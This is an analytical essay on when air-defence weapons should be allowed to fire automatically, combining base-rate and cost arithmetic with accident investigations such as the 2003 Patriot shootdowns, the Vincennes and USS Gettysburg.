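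A good record in the quiet sky is weak evidence that the rule will be safe in a busy one. Over ten periods of 400 flights, the rule has about a two-in-three chance of making no mistakes, and its users would probably come to trust it. In a single period of 40,000 flights, the chance of at least one mistake is 98%. Cutting the share of wrong engagements to 1% in that traffic would require a rule that matches only about one friendly flight in 400,000. Such a rule would be 40 times more selective than the current one and would probably miss some of the real missiles.

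This fits with *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which argues more generally that you can rarely tell from a military system alone whether using it is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

Real crews combine several sources of identification. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, shows how to combine four: an IFF query, a visual sighting, equipment that recognises aircraft types without their cooperation, and a network of shared reports. In his example, which uses made-up performance figures to illustrate the method, 90% of hostile aircraft fail to answer the IFF query, but so do 40% of friendly ones, so silence only about doubles the odds that a track is hostile.

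By Ralston's figures, an enemy is 270 times as likely as a friend to make all four sources point to "hostile". The probability that such a track is hostile also depends on how many unidentified tracks are friendly. It is 97% if 90% are friendly, 73% if 99% are, and 21% if 99.9% are. In the last case, a crew that fired on such a track would usually hit a friend.

The four sources in Ralston's example can produce 54 combinations of answers. Ralston ranks these by how strongly they suggest an enemy, and a commander chooses how far down the ranking to permit fire. The options range from "never fire", which guarantees that no friend dies, to "always fire", which guarantees that every enemy is engaged. When traffic changes, the ranking stays the same but the sensible cut-off moves. A headquarters could therefore review the cut-off often and the whole scheme more rarely, as long as the sources'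 performance doesn't change. Ralston expects it to vary with training, theatre and conditions.

The ranking exposes ways that rules written in words can go wrong. Ralston gives the example of a rule that permits fire if either the visual sighting or the recognition equipment indicates an enemy, and neither IFF nor the network indicates a friend. This rule permits fire even at an aircraft that an observer has identified as friendly, if the recognition equipment indicates an enemy, IFF gets no reply and the network provides no identification. On Ralston's figures, with 90% of unidentified tracks friendly, such an aircraft is slightly more likely to be a friend than an enemy.

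His method assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently, and he warns that they may not. If the network only repeats the recognition equipment's report, it adds no evidence. When 99% of tracks are friendly, leaving the network's report out of the calculation lowers the probability that a track is hostile from 73% to 41%. A crew that received the same report twice could easily count it as two separate reports.

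The arithmetic also assumes that every track is either a friend or an enemy. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) argue that in many real settings, what counts as a signal varies with context and over time. They propose rating each case on a scale from clearly absent to clearly present. An enemy transport plane might be a target on Monday but not on Tuesday, after a ceasefire. A count of aircraft would not reveal that change, because the same planes would still be flying.

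### When automatic mode is worth its risks

A high share of wrong engagements does not by itself mean that a commander should avoid automatic mode. If the alternative is that missiles get through, 29% might be acceptable, horrible as it is. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a test for choosing between a person and a machine in detecting failures. It uses the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how common failures are. Applied to a weapon, with costs counted as losses, automatic mode is the better choice when

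**M × (reduction in missed attacks) × (cost of a missed attack) > N × (increase in wrong engagements) × (cost of a wrong engagement)**

where M is the number of real attacks expected, N is the number of friendly flights, and the reduction and the increase are rates, per attack and per flight.

The same rule as before misses no missiles and wrongly matches one friendly flight in 10,000. Suppose a crew approving each shot fails to fire in time at 20% of missiles, but wrongly engages only one friendly flight in 100,000. The last column below shows how many times worse a missed attack must be than a wrong engagement before automatic mode is the better choice.

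| Missiles | Friendly flights | Extra missiles engaged | Extra wrong engagements | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 2 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 20 | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 18 |

In the quiet sky, automatic mode is right under almost any view of how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrong engagement. In the busy sky with one missile expected, it is justified only if the commander thinks a missed attack is at least 18 times as bad. That view is arguable if the friendly flights are all fighters with one or two people aboard and the missile's target is a warship, since the attack on the Stark killed 37. It is much harder to defend if some of the flights are airliners.

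The answer also depends on the speed of the threat. The faster missile leaves a crew seven seconds, so the crew might fail to fire in time at 60% of such missiles. With ten missiles and 40,000 flights, the break-even ratio then falls from 1.8 to 0.6. Against slow drones, the crew might fail to fire in time at only 2%, and the ratio rises to 18. A single setting for every kind of target is therefore unlikely to be right. Patriot's later rules are consistent with this. According to Brookings, US crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but may use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

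A commander could also use the condition to decide when to review the authorisation. If ten missiles are expected and both kinds of error are weighted equally, the two sides of the condition balance at about 22,000 friendly flights. An order could say that automatic mode lapses once traffic passes that level. The exact figure would be hard to defend, but the limit would at least make someone notice that traffic had grown.

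Withholding permission also causes losses, which the condition includes. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, sketched total casualties against the strictness of measures to prevent friendly fire. As the measures get stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, and beyond some point the total rises too. The curve is a sketch and does not show where that point is. The study suggests that forces with clearly better weapons than their enemy might save lives with more cautious rules, since many American shooters in the 1991 Gulf War were in no immediate danger. It adds that fighting more slowly might have spoiled the plan to surround the Iraqi army. The risk of friendly fire can also limit tactics before anyone shoots, and *Who Goes There* names it as the main constraint on using fighters and air-defence missiles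 in the same area.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on error rates that nobody knows well. Scharre recalls Richard Feynman's finding, after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. If the weapon's real error rate were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the ratio in the table's third row would rise from 1.8 to about 20. Two officers using the same formula in good faith could therefore reach opposite decisions because they assumed different error rates.

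The condition leaves out the enemy's response. An opponent who learns the criteria can empty the magazine by sending cheap decoys that meet them, or build a missile that does not. The condition also assumes that every missile engaged is stopped and that the crew performs just as well when the sky gets busier. It adds up average losses as though each mistake happened separately.

### Rules that combine badly

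Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that accidents are "normal" in some systems, meaning they are bound to happen eventually however careful the operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to step in.

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed it. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its warning light failed. This all took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and over two hours to find the open one.

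A missile defence has both properties, and automatic mode deliberately tightens the coupling by removing the pause before firing. Rules that are sound individually can combine badly, as with the two Aegis statements that would together have engaged an airliner avoiding a storm. New surroundings can also expose a fault. Scharre mentions eight F-22 fighters whose computers all failed when the aircraft first crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how crossing this well-known line would affect the software.

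That story also shows why identical machines are a particular worry. Human crews tend to make different mistakes, so one crew's blunder seldom spreads, but ten ships can all load the same faulty settings. Suppose the expected number of wrong engagements in a campaign is four. That could mean about four separate accidents over several weeks, or a one-in-ten chance of 40 in an afternoon. These are equal under the expected-loss condition. A commander shouldn't treat them as equal, because people can learn from the first accident before the second happens, and because 40 losses at once might cripple an air force or start a war.

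Scharre measures this danger by "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do before a person corrects it. It grows with the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition, and with the time a person takes to notice the problem. He worries most about unsupervised weapons and less about today's supervised defences, partly because someone on site can physically disable them. A counter-drone network run from a distant control room lacks that protection, and a software failure might also disable the stop command.

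CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* finds that common fears about autonomous weapons either don't match the technology or overlook the larger process in which armed forces use them, and it judges the real risk behind those fears to be low. The process does matter. A limit of 200 rounds, for example, would stop a runaway gun whatever its software did. But planners, lawyers and commanders can remove only the mistakes they notice, and the accidents Perrow describes arise from combinations of failures that nobody thought to look for.

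The worst combination might involve a rival's automatic weapon. If two rival warships were 20 km apart, both in automatic mode, a false track could make one launch an interceptor towards the other. The second ship's computer would detect a fast object coming from a rival and launch at it, and the first ship's computer would then register an attack. Both ships would have followed purely defensive rules, and they would have exchanged fire without either captain choosing to fight. At 900 metres a second, each flight would take about 22 seconds.

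Stock markets offer a partial precedent. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes, after a program sold a large holding unusually fast and other firms' trading programs reacted. Years later, regulators and researchers still disagreed about how much each cause contributed. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices drop too fast, but as Scharre points out, war has no outside authority that can impose a halt. A person who approves each shot acts somewhat like a trading halt, because the chain of automatic reactions stops whenever he declines.

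The comparison has limits, because interceptors aimed at missiles usually fall into the sea if they miss, so two defences might waste their ammunition on each other and stop. The danger is greater if the rules let a weapon fire back at the ship that launched, or treat a radar lock as an attack. A single machine might also be enough to cause escalation if it fired wrongly and people responded in anger. Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), suggests that an accident at sea could be one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China.

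People have also broken such a chain. In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead, because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. He was using a base-rate argument, weighing the alarm against how unlikely such an attack was. The crew of a ship facing a sea-skimming missile does not have the minutes he had to do this.

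Perrow's theory is hard to test because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. A clean record can always be explained by the system not having run for long enough. A captain therefore cannot use the theory to decide when to switch on automatic mode. It is more useful to designers, because it suggests adding slack where practical, through short bursts, ammunition limits and a pause after any engagement that looks odd.

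High-reliability theory offers a more hopeful answer. Its supporters study organisations that run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few accidents, and they credit habits such as deferring to whoever knows most, investigating near misses and letting authority move up or down as the situation requires. *Machine Failing* cites the US Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines as examples. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then began a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified, rather than the 13 or so expected at the old rate.

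Scharre doubts that every force in every country could copy this, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. That comparison arguably supports the opposing theory, since it suggests that the organisation matters as well as the machine. Ding criticises both theories as too narrow for software-heavy weapons. Ding traces some accidents to how armed forces buy and develop the software, and even a well-drilled crew can do little about a fault introduced by an update.

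Crews of automatic defences also have fewer near misses to learn from than a carrier's crew, which launches and recovers aircraft day after day. A gun crew might never fire in automatic mode at a real attack. Unless somebody records which passing aircraft the gun would have engaged, a crew with a dangerous permission will have the same clean record as a crew with a sound one.

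## What accident investigations found when the wrong aircraft was shot down

Gun crews may have few near misses to study, but armed forces investigate when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft. Investigators can examine wreckage and recordings and interview witnesses, so their reports show in unusual detail how a permission to fire went wrong. In most cases, though, a person ordered the shot, and these need to be separated from the cases in which the weapon fired automatically.

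### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent from 17,938 feet. A US Army Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen displayed the second jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile instantly killed the Tornado's two crew members.

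The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The board found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. Much of its criticism therefore concerned the permission those rules gave.

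Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by how they flew and by other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

It also judged that the rules of engagement were "not robust enough" to keep a friendly aircraft from being taken for a missile and shot down in self-defence. Permission to shoot at a missile that is about to hit you is very narrow as written, but the computer determined what counted as such a missile. In practice, the permission therefore covered anything that flew like any anti-radiation missile in the world.

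Patriot's role in the war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. The permission to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence was in addition to that role. Planners may have given it less thought for that reason, though this explanation does not appear in either inquiry's published summary.

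The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training covered generic threats and included little on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms. The RAF board believed that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The training can fairly be criticised, but waiting is a lot to ask of people who think a missile is heading for their own radar, because they may die if they are wrong.

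The board also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. The term here means that the battery was working largely on its own, not that it was set to fire automatically. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

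IFF had failed on both the battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used two IFF modes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, perhaps because the battery was so isolated. On the Tornado, ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The missing Mode 1 codes would have mattered only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode, which a complete loss of power would have prevented.

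There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The same difficulty affects any permission to fire that lapses when IFF fails, like the one for the invented coastal gun. Such a rule works when the gun's own equipment breaks down and somebody sees a warning light, but not when the fault is in a friendly aircraft and neither its crew nor the gun's operators know about it.

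The Tornado was also where it was supposed to be, and it followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. But whoever wrote those procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

The American account was simpler. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day, Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies, since fixing the Tornado's transponder protects only Tornados, while tightening the criteria protects every aircraft whose transponder might fail.

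### The F/A-18 and the near miss

On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado took off, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which drew on the inquiry's summary, two Patriot batteries had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. The computer had classed the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, whereas it had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

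According to Hawley, the battery was in automatic mode when an officer gave the misunderstood "ready" order, which makes this the clearest case of an automatic weapon shooting down a friendly aircraft.

The rule limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would have kept automatic mode from firing at the Tornado, but not at White's jet, which the computer had labelled a ballistic missile. The second battery's agreement was probably weak evidence, too. Ralston's warning about sources that make the same mistakes applies to two radars of the same design, running similar software and tracking the same jet.

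The official summary said that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching missiles but gave no details, so it is unclear whether the "ready" order was the violation. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), the summary came out more than 20 months after White's death, partly because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings. Nobody was disciplined. White's father, an Air Force veteran, told reporters he did not personally blame the soldiers.

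Between the two losses, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. He thought the battery was an enemy one. He reasoned much as the Patriot crew had the night before, since a radar lock looks like the start of an attack and the rules allow self-defence.

Other pilots had similar scares. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who found that aircrews' stress rose noticeably whenever they flew within Patriot's range. More than a few dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and made frantic radio calls to get a Patriot radar to break its lock.

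In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of the system, said the Army should have stood it down until they knew why Patriot was hitting friendly planes. Doing so after the Tornado was shot down would have saved White. It would also have left troops and ports without their main defence against any ballistic missiles Iraq fired in the meantime, some of which planners feared might carry chemical warheads.

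### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's missile defence had been a substantial success. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot had orders to defend, and Patriot engaged all nine. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, while the U.S. Army (2004) claimed success in all nine. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

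During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel gave the ratio of friends to enemies as 4,000 to one, though the exact figure is a little over 4,500. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were probably millions of occasions when a battery could detect a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure had many chances to happen.

The panel concluded that Patriot's way of operating was "a poor match" for the war in Iraq. The Army's procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which makes sense when missiles arrive in large numbers. In Iraq, few missiles arrived and many friendly aircraft were flying, so the base-rate problem applied and any given alarm was more likely to be false.

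The panel criticised IFF almost as strongly. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. The Army's own lessons-learned centre also reported in a briefing that electronic means of identifying aircraft had shown "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An air-defence officer who treated the lack of an IFF reply as strong evidence that an aircraft was hostile was therefore relying on an assumption that exercises had already disproved.

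The panel found that the links between Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes, and the ability to match their tracks, were "simply not there", although officials tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged and matched tracks. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". The Tornado battery was an extreme case because its equipment had not arrived, but a fully equipped battery would still have lacked much of the information about what was in the air.

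The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were fratricides, meaning attacks on one's own side, and called this rate unacceptable. The figure matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets. The other nine targets were missiles.

The 18% depends on how many missiles Iraq fired as well as on how Patriot performed. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and Patriot had still hit two friendly aircraft, the share would have been about 1%, and the same three men would have died. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. A commander deciding whether to use automatic mode in another war would need that rate, along with a forecast of air traffic and threats, much more than the 18%.

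He would also need to know how many of the nine missiles would have got through if crews had needed to approve each shot. Neither the panel's public summary nor the Army's statement estimates this. Without an estimate, the 2003 record can show that automatic operation did harm, but not whether the protection it gave justified that harm.

### What changed after 2003

The commander of the Army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory to study how people had performed, alongside the official inquiry. Its team avoided putting too much blame on the crews. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the team traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The crews had done what the Army taught them, and the team found "no surprises" in the result. It recommended changes to command and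 control and to training, and spent about three years helping to implement some of them.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over a battery's main actions, which would mean new displays, software and training. It also called for a repaired Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors do not depend on a transponder, but a pilot with battle damage or little fuel may not be able to stay in one.

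To address the hidden fault, the head of RAF Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

Patriot's later rule limits automatic mode to ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. Under that rule, automatic mode could have fired at both jets lost in 2003, because the computer had labelled one a ballistic missile and the other an anti-radiation missile. The rule therefore protects friendly aircraft only to the extent that the classification has improved.

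More operator control also has a drawback, which the panel partly acknowledged. It expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. An operator would then have more to check and less time for each decision. The panel did not say how much automatic operation to give up in such a war, and there is probably no single answer.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

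A crew can make much the same mistake even when no weapon fires automatically. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired at it. They destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

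The Navy's rules in the Gulf became more permissive after the attack on the Stark. In April 1988 President Reagan authorised American ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018). Previously they could fire only in self-defence or if they perceived hostile intent towards an American ship. The new authority did not cover an aircraft approaching the Vincennes, so Rogers fired under the older permission to defend his ship. But Washington had been encouraging captains in the Gulf to do more, and only a year had passed since the Stark had failed to fire in time.

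The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the Pentagon stressed a captain's principal responsibility to protect his ship, and gave great weight to the fact that the aircraft had not answered 12 broadcast warnings. An unanswered warning is ambiguous in the same way as an unanswered IFF query, because a hostile pilot would ignore it but an airline crew might not hear it or might not realise that it concerned them.

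The ship's equipment correctly recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code, while people in the control room were reporting a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. That Iranian website is a secondary source with an obvious interest in the case, but its account fits Time's 1988 article *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, in which Pentagon officials said that sailors had misread the radar data under the pressure of combat and passed faulty information to Rogers. The website also reports that a nearby American ship, USS Sides, classed the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

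Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). On this reading, an unknown aircraft counted as hostile until something showed otherwise, which is close to "weapons free". A broad permission for self-defence, a gun battle and a wrong report over the ship's internal circuits were enough to produce that rule without a written order.

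An automatic system with the right rule might have spared Flight 655. The invented Aegis statement for missiles flying below 200 feet, for example, would have excluded a climbing airliner. But a system set to treat any aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile if it closed on the ship and ignored warnings would have shot down Flight 655, as Rogers did, even if no one had misread a screen.

The Pentagon blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a battle. It found that the crew had made crucial errors but did not hold them responsible. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a memorandum in which the defence secretary directed that one officer's censure be withdrawn. The public debate was mostly about the crew, but if a crew can act acceptably under the rules and still kill 290 civilians, the rules deserve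 at least as much attention.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

A similar error occurred in the Red Sea despite modern equipment. Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit its target after the jet's two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

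A year later, the Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation, which showed that a warship does not always know which aircraft are its own. The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but had sailed with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. She had rejoined the group three days before the shootdown and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis in Yemen.

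The aircraft took off for the attack at about five in the afternoon. From about six until just after nine, the ship was without Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis then hit back with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the fleet. The captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised by this change and called his superiors to object. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives this timeline and reports that the air-defence plan had not reached every unit involved.

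By 11.25 pm the people watching the Gettysburg's screens believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Several systems could have shown them they were wrong, but all had problems. The IFF system could have identified the jets, but it had been failing on and off for weeks, sometimes showing out-of-date replies and sometimes failing to match replies to the shared air picture. Link 16 had also been degraded, including the part that reports friendly aircraft's positions. The ship had kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

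The crew on duty did not know that IFF was not working. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles like those the Houthis had been firing. The fault was in the ship, whereas in the Tornado case it was in the aircraft. Others aboard had seen the fault, but the information had not reached the crew on duty.

The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed may have done more harm than any of the broken equipment. A crew that thinks no friendly aircraft are still in the air will mistake almost any fast track heading for the ship for a missile, and will tend to see a missing IFF reply as confirmation.

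Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. At 11.25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile was. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and the ship fired the second missile within about a minute of the first. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have prevented that second shot.

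The investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent, but accepted that some of what led to it was beyond his control. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group from worn equipment and limited practice.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the ship fired automatically. The captain decided to fire, relying on assumptions that had become outdated that evening and on a team that had rarely worked together. A strike-group official told investigators that the joint training had been too short for people to find out what did not work and try something else. In an automatic setting, the ship would have used the same IFF and links. It might have fired less readily if its criteria had required a target to have a missile's speed and height,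 or it might have fired at all three jets.

The faulty link between Aegis and IFF affected ships across the fleet, a senior officer told The War Zone. More than 30 warships had by then taken part in the fighting, so other crews had probably relied on the same software without a mistaken shootdown revealing the fault to them. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives.

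### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the evening of 1 March 2026, Washington time, during a war with Iran. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking when Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The loss at first looked like another failure of ground-based air defence.

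A fighter, rather than a ground-based weapon, may have shot down the jets. *The Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) described this as uncorroborated. It also relayed a claim by masked men on Iranian state television that they had flown a low-level raid that confused the Kuwaitis. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service listed the jets as lost to friendly fire, which establishes that friendly forces shot them down but not how.

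The incident is not yet evidence for or against automatic fire. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, it belongs with the losses that a person ordered. If a ground battery fired them, nobody has said publicly which mode the battery was in.

### Who fired, and what remains secret

| Loss | Who or what fired | Mistaken for | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain ordered it | Fighter | 290 |
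| Tornado, 2003 | The crew launched, on the British account; mode not stated | Anti-radiation missile | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot in automatic mode, after the order to "ready" | Ballistic missile | 1 |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | The captain ordered it | Anti-ship missile | 0 |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Unconfirmed; reportedly a fighter pilot | Unknown | 0 |

It is unclear which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. The British account describes a crew deciding to fire and launching, which sounds like semi-automatic mode. But Hawley wrote that commanders *kept* the batteries in automatic mode afterwards, which suggests that they were already using it. In automatic mode, the crew's minute would have been time to stop the shot. Either way, people who trusted the computer's label had a chance to prevent the launch and did not take it.

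Only one of the 293 deaths followed a shot that was clearly automatic, but this does not show that automatic mode is safer. Crews approve most shots at aircraft themselves, so they would make most of the mistakes even if automatic mode were much more error-prone. Comparing the two would require the hours weapons spent in each mode and the number of friendly aircraft in range, which armed forces do not publish.

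There are also too few cases to estimate a rate precisely. Two Patriot losses in 41,000 sorties average about one in 20,000, but if each flight carried the same small, independent risk, a true rate anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 170,000 would be consistent with that record. Even this range is probably too precise, because the risk varied between flights: some aircraft flew over several batteries and others went nowhere near one.

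Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was. Investigators know that the aircraft was friendly, so they see every missing IFF reply and unread message as a warning that somebody should have noticed. Crews see the same signs when the track is a missile. To judge fairly whether the battery that shot down the Tornado should have waited, one would want to know how often waiting would have been fatal against an anti-radiation missile, which accident investigators have no reason to work out.

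Much of the evidence also remains secret. The Defense Science Board published a short summary, but its full report is classified. The Pentagon released a 53-page unclassified version of its Vincennes report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg, including what happened to those responsible. The exact speeds, heights and headings that made a jet count as a missile would be the most useful details for commanders checking their own settings, but also for an enemy.

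Short official summaries can mislead by what they leave out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shooting to poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough, but does not mention IFF or Link 16. Central Command's account of the Tornado shooting cited the aircraft's transponder but left out Patriot's broad criteria. A reader of both summaries would attribute the shootings to the Navy's sailors and the RAF's transponder, and would learn nothing about the settings on either weapon.

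Investigations also begin only after something has gone wrong. Each time a pilot dropped chaff to shake off a Patriot radar in 2003, the incident could have shown that the criteria were too broad, and some of these incidents possibly happened before the Tornado took off. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the number of such incidents.

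## The operating record: interceptions, missed attacks and counter-drone use

Armed forces also investigate when an attack gets past a defence that never fired. These inquiries are harder to interpret than inquiries into shootdowns, because investigators have to judge what the weapon would have done if someone had switched it on. The better documented cases include attacks on two warships and a desert outpost.

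### USS Stark, 1987

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the formal investigation into the attack on the Stark, found that the Phalanx was in standby throughout and that nobody had set it even to manual. This contradicted Captain Glenn Brindel's claim that the crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile exploded. Sharp also placed Brindel in his cabin at the time, although Brindel told the Los Angeles Times that he was in the command centre. Sharp's account, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released in redacted form, is probably more reliable because he held formal hearings and checked the testimony against recorded radio traffic.

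The crew had more time than Brindel suggested. An American radar plane had been tracking the Iraqi Mirage jet for about an hour, and the Stark's own radar found it roughly ten minutes before the first missile hit. At 9.03 pm an operator asked to warn the pilot by radio. The tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence while the captain was elsewhere, told him to wait. At 9.05 the Mirage turned straight towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the control room noticed. The pilot fired at 9.07, and the first missile struck at 9.09.

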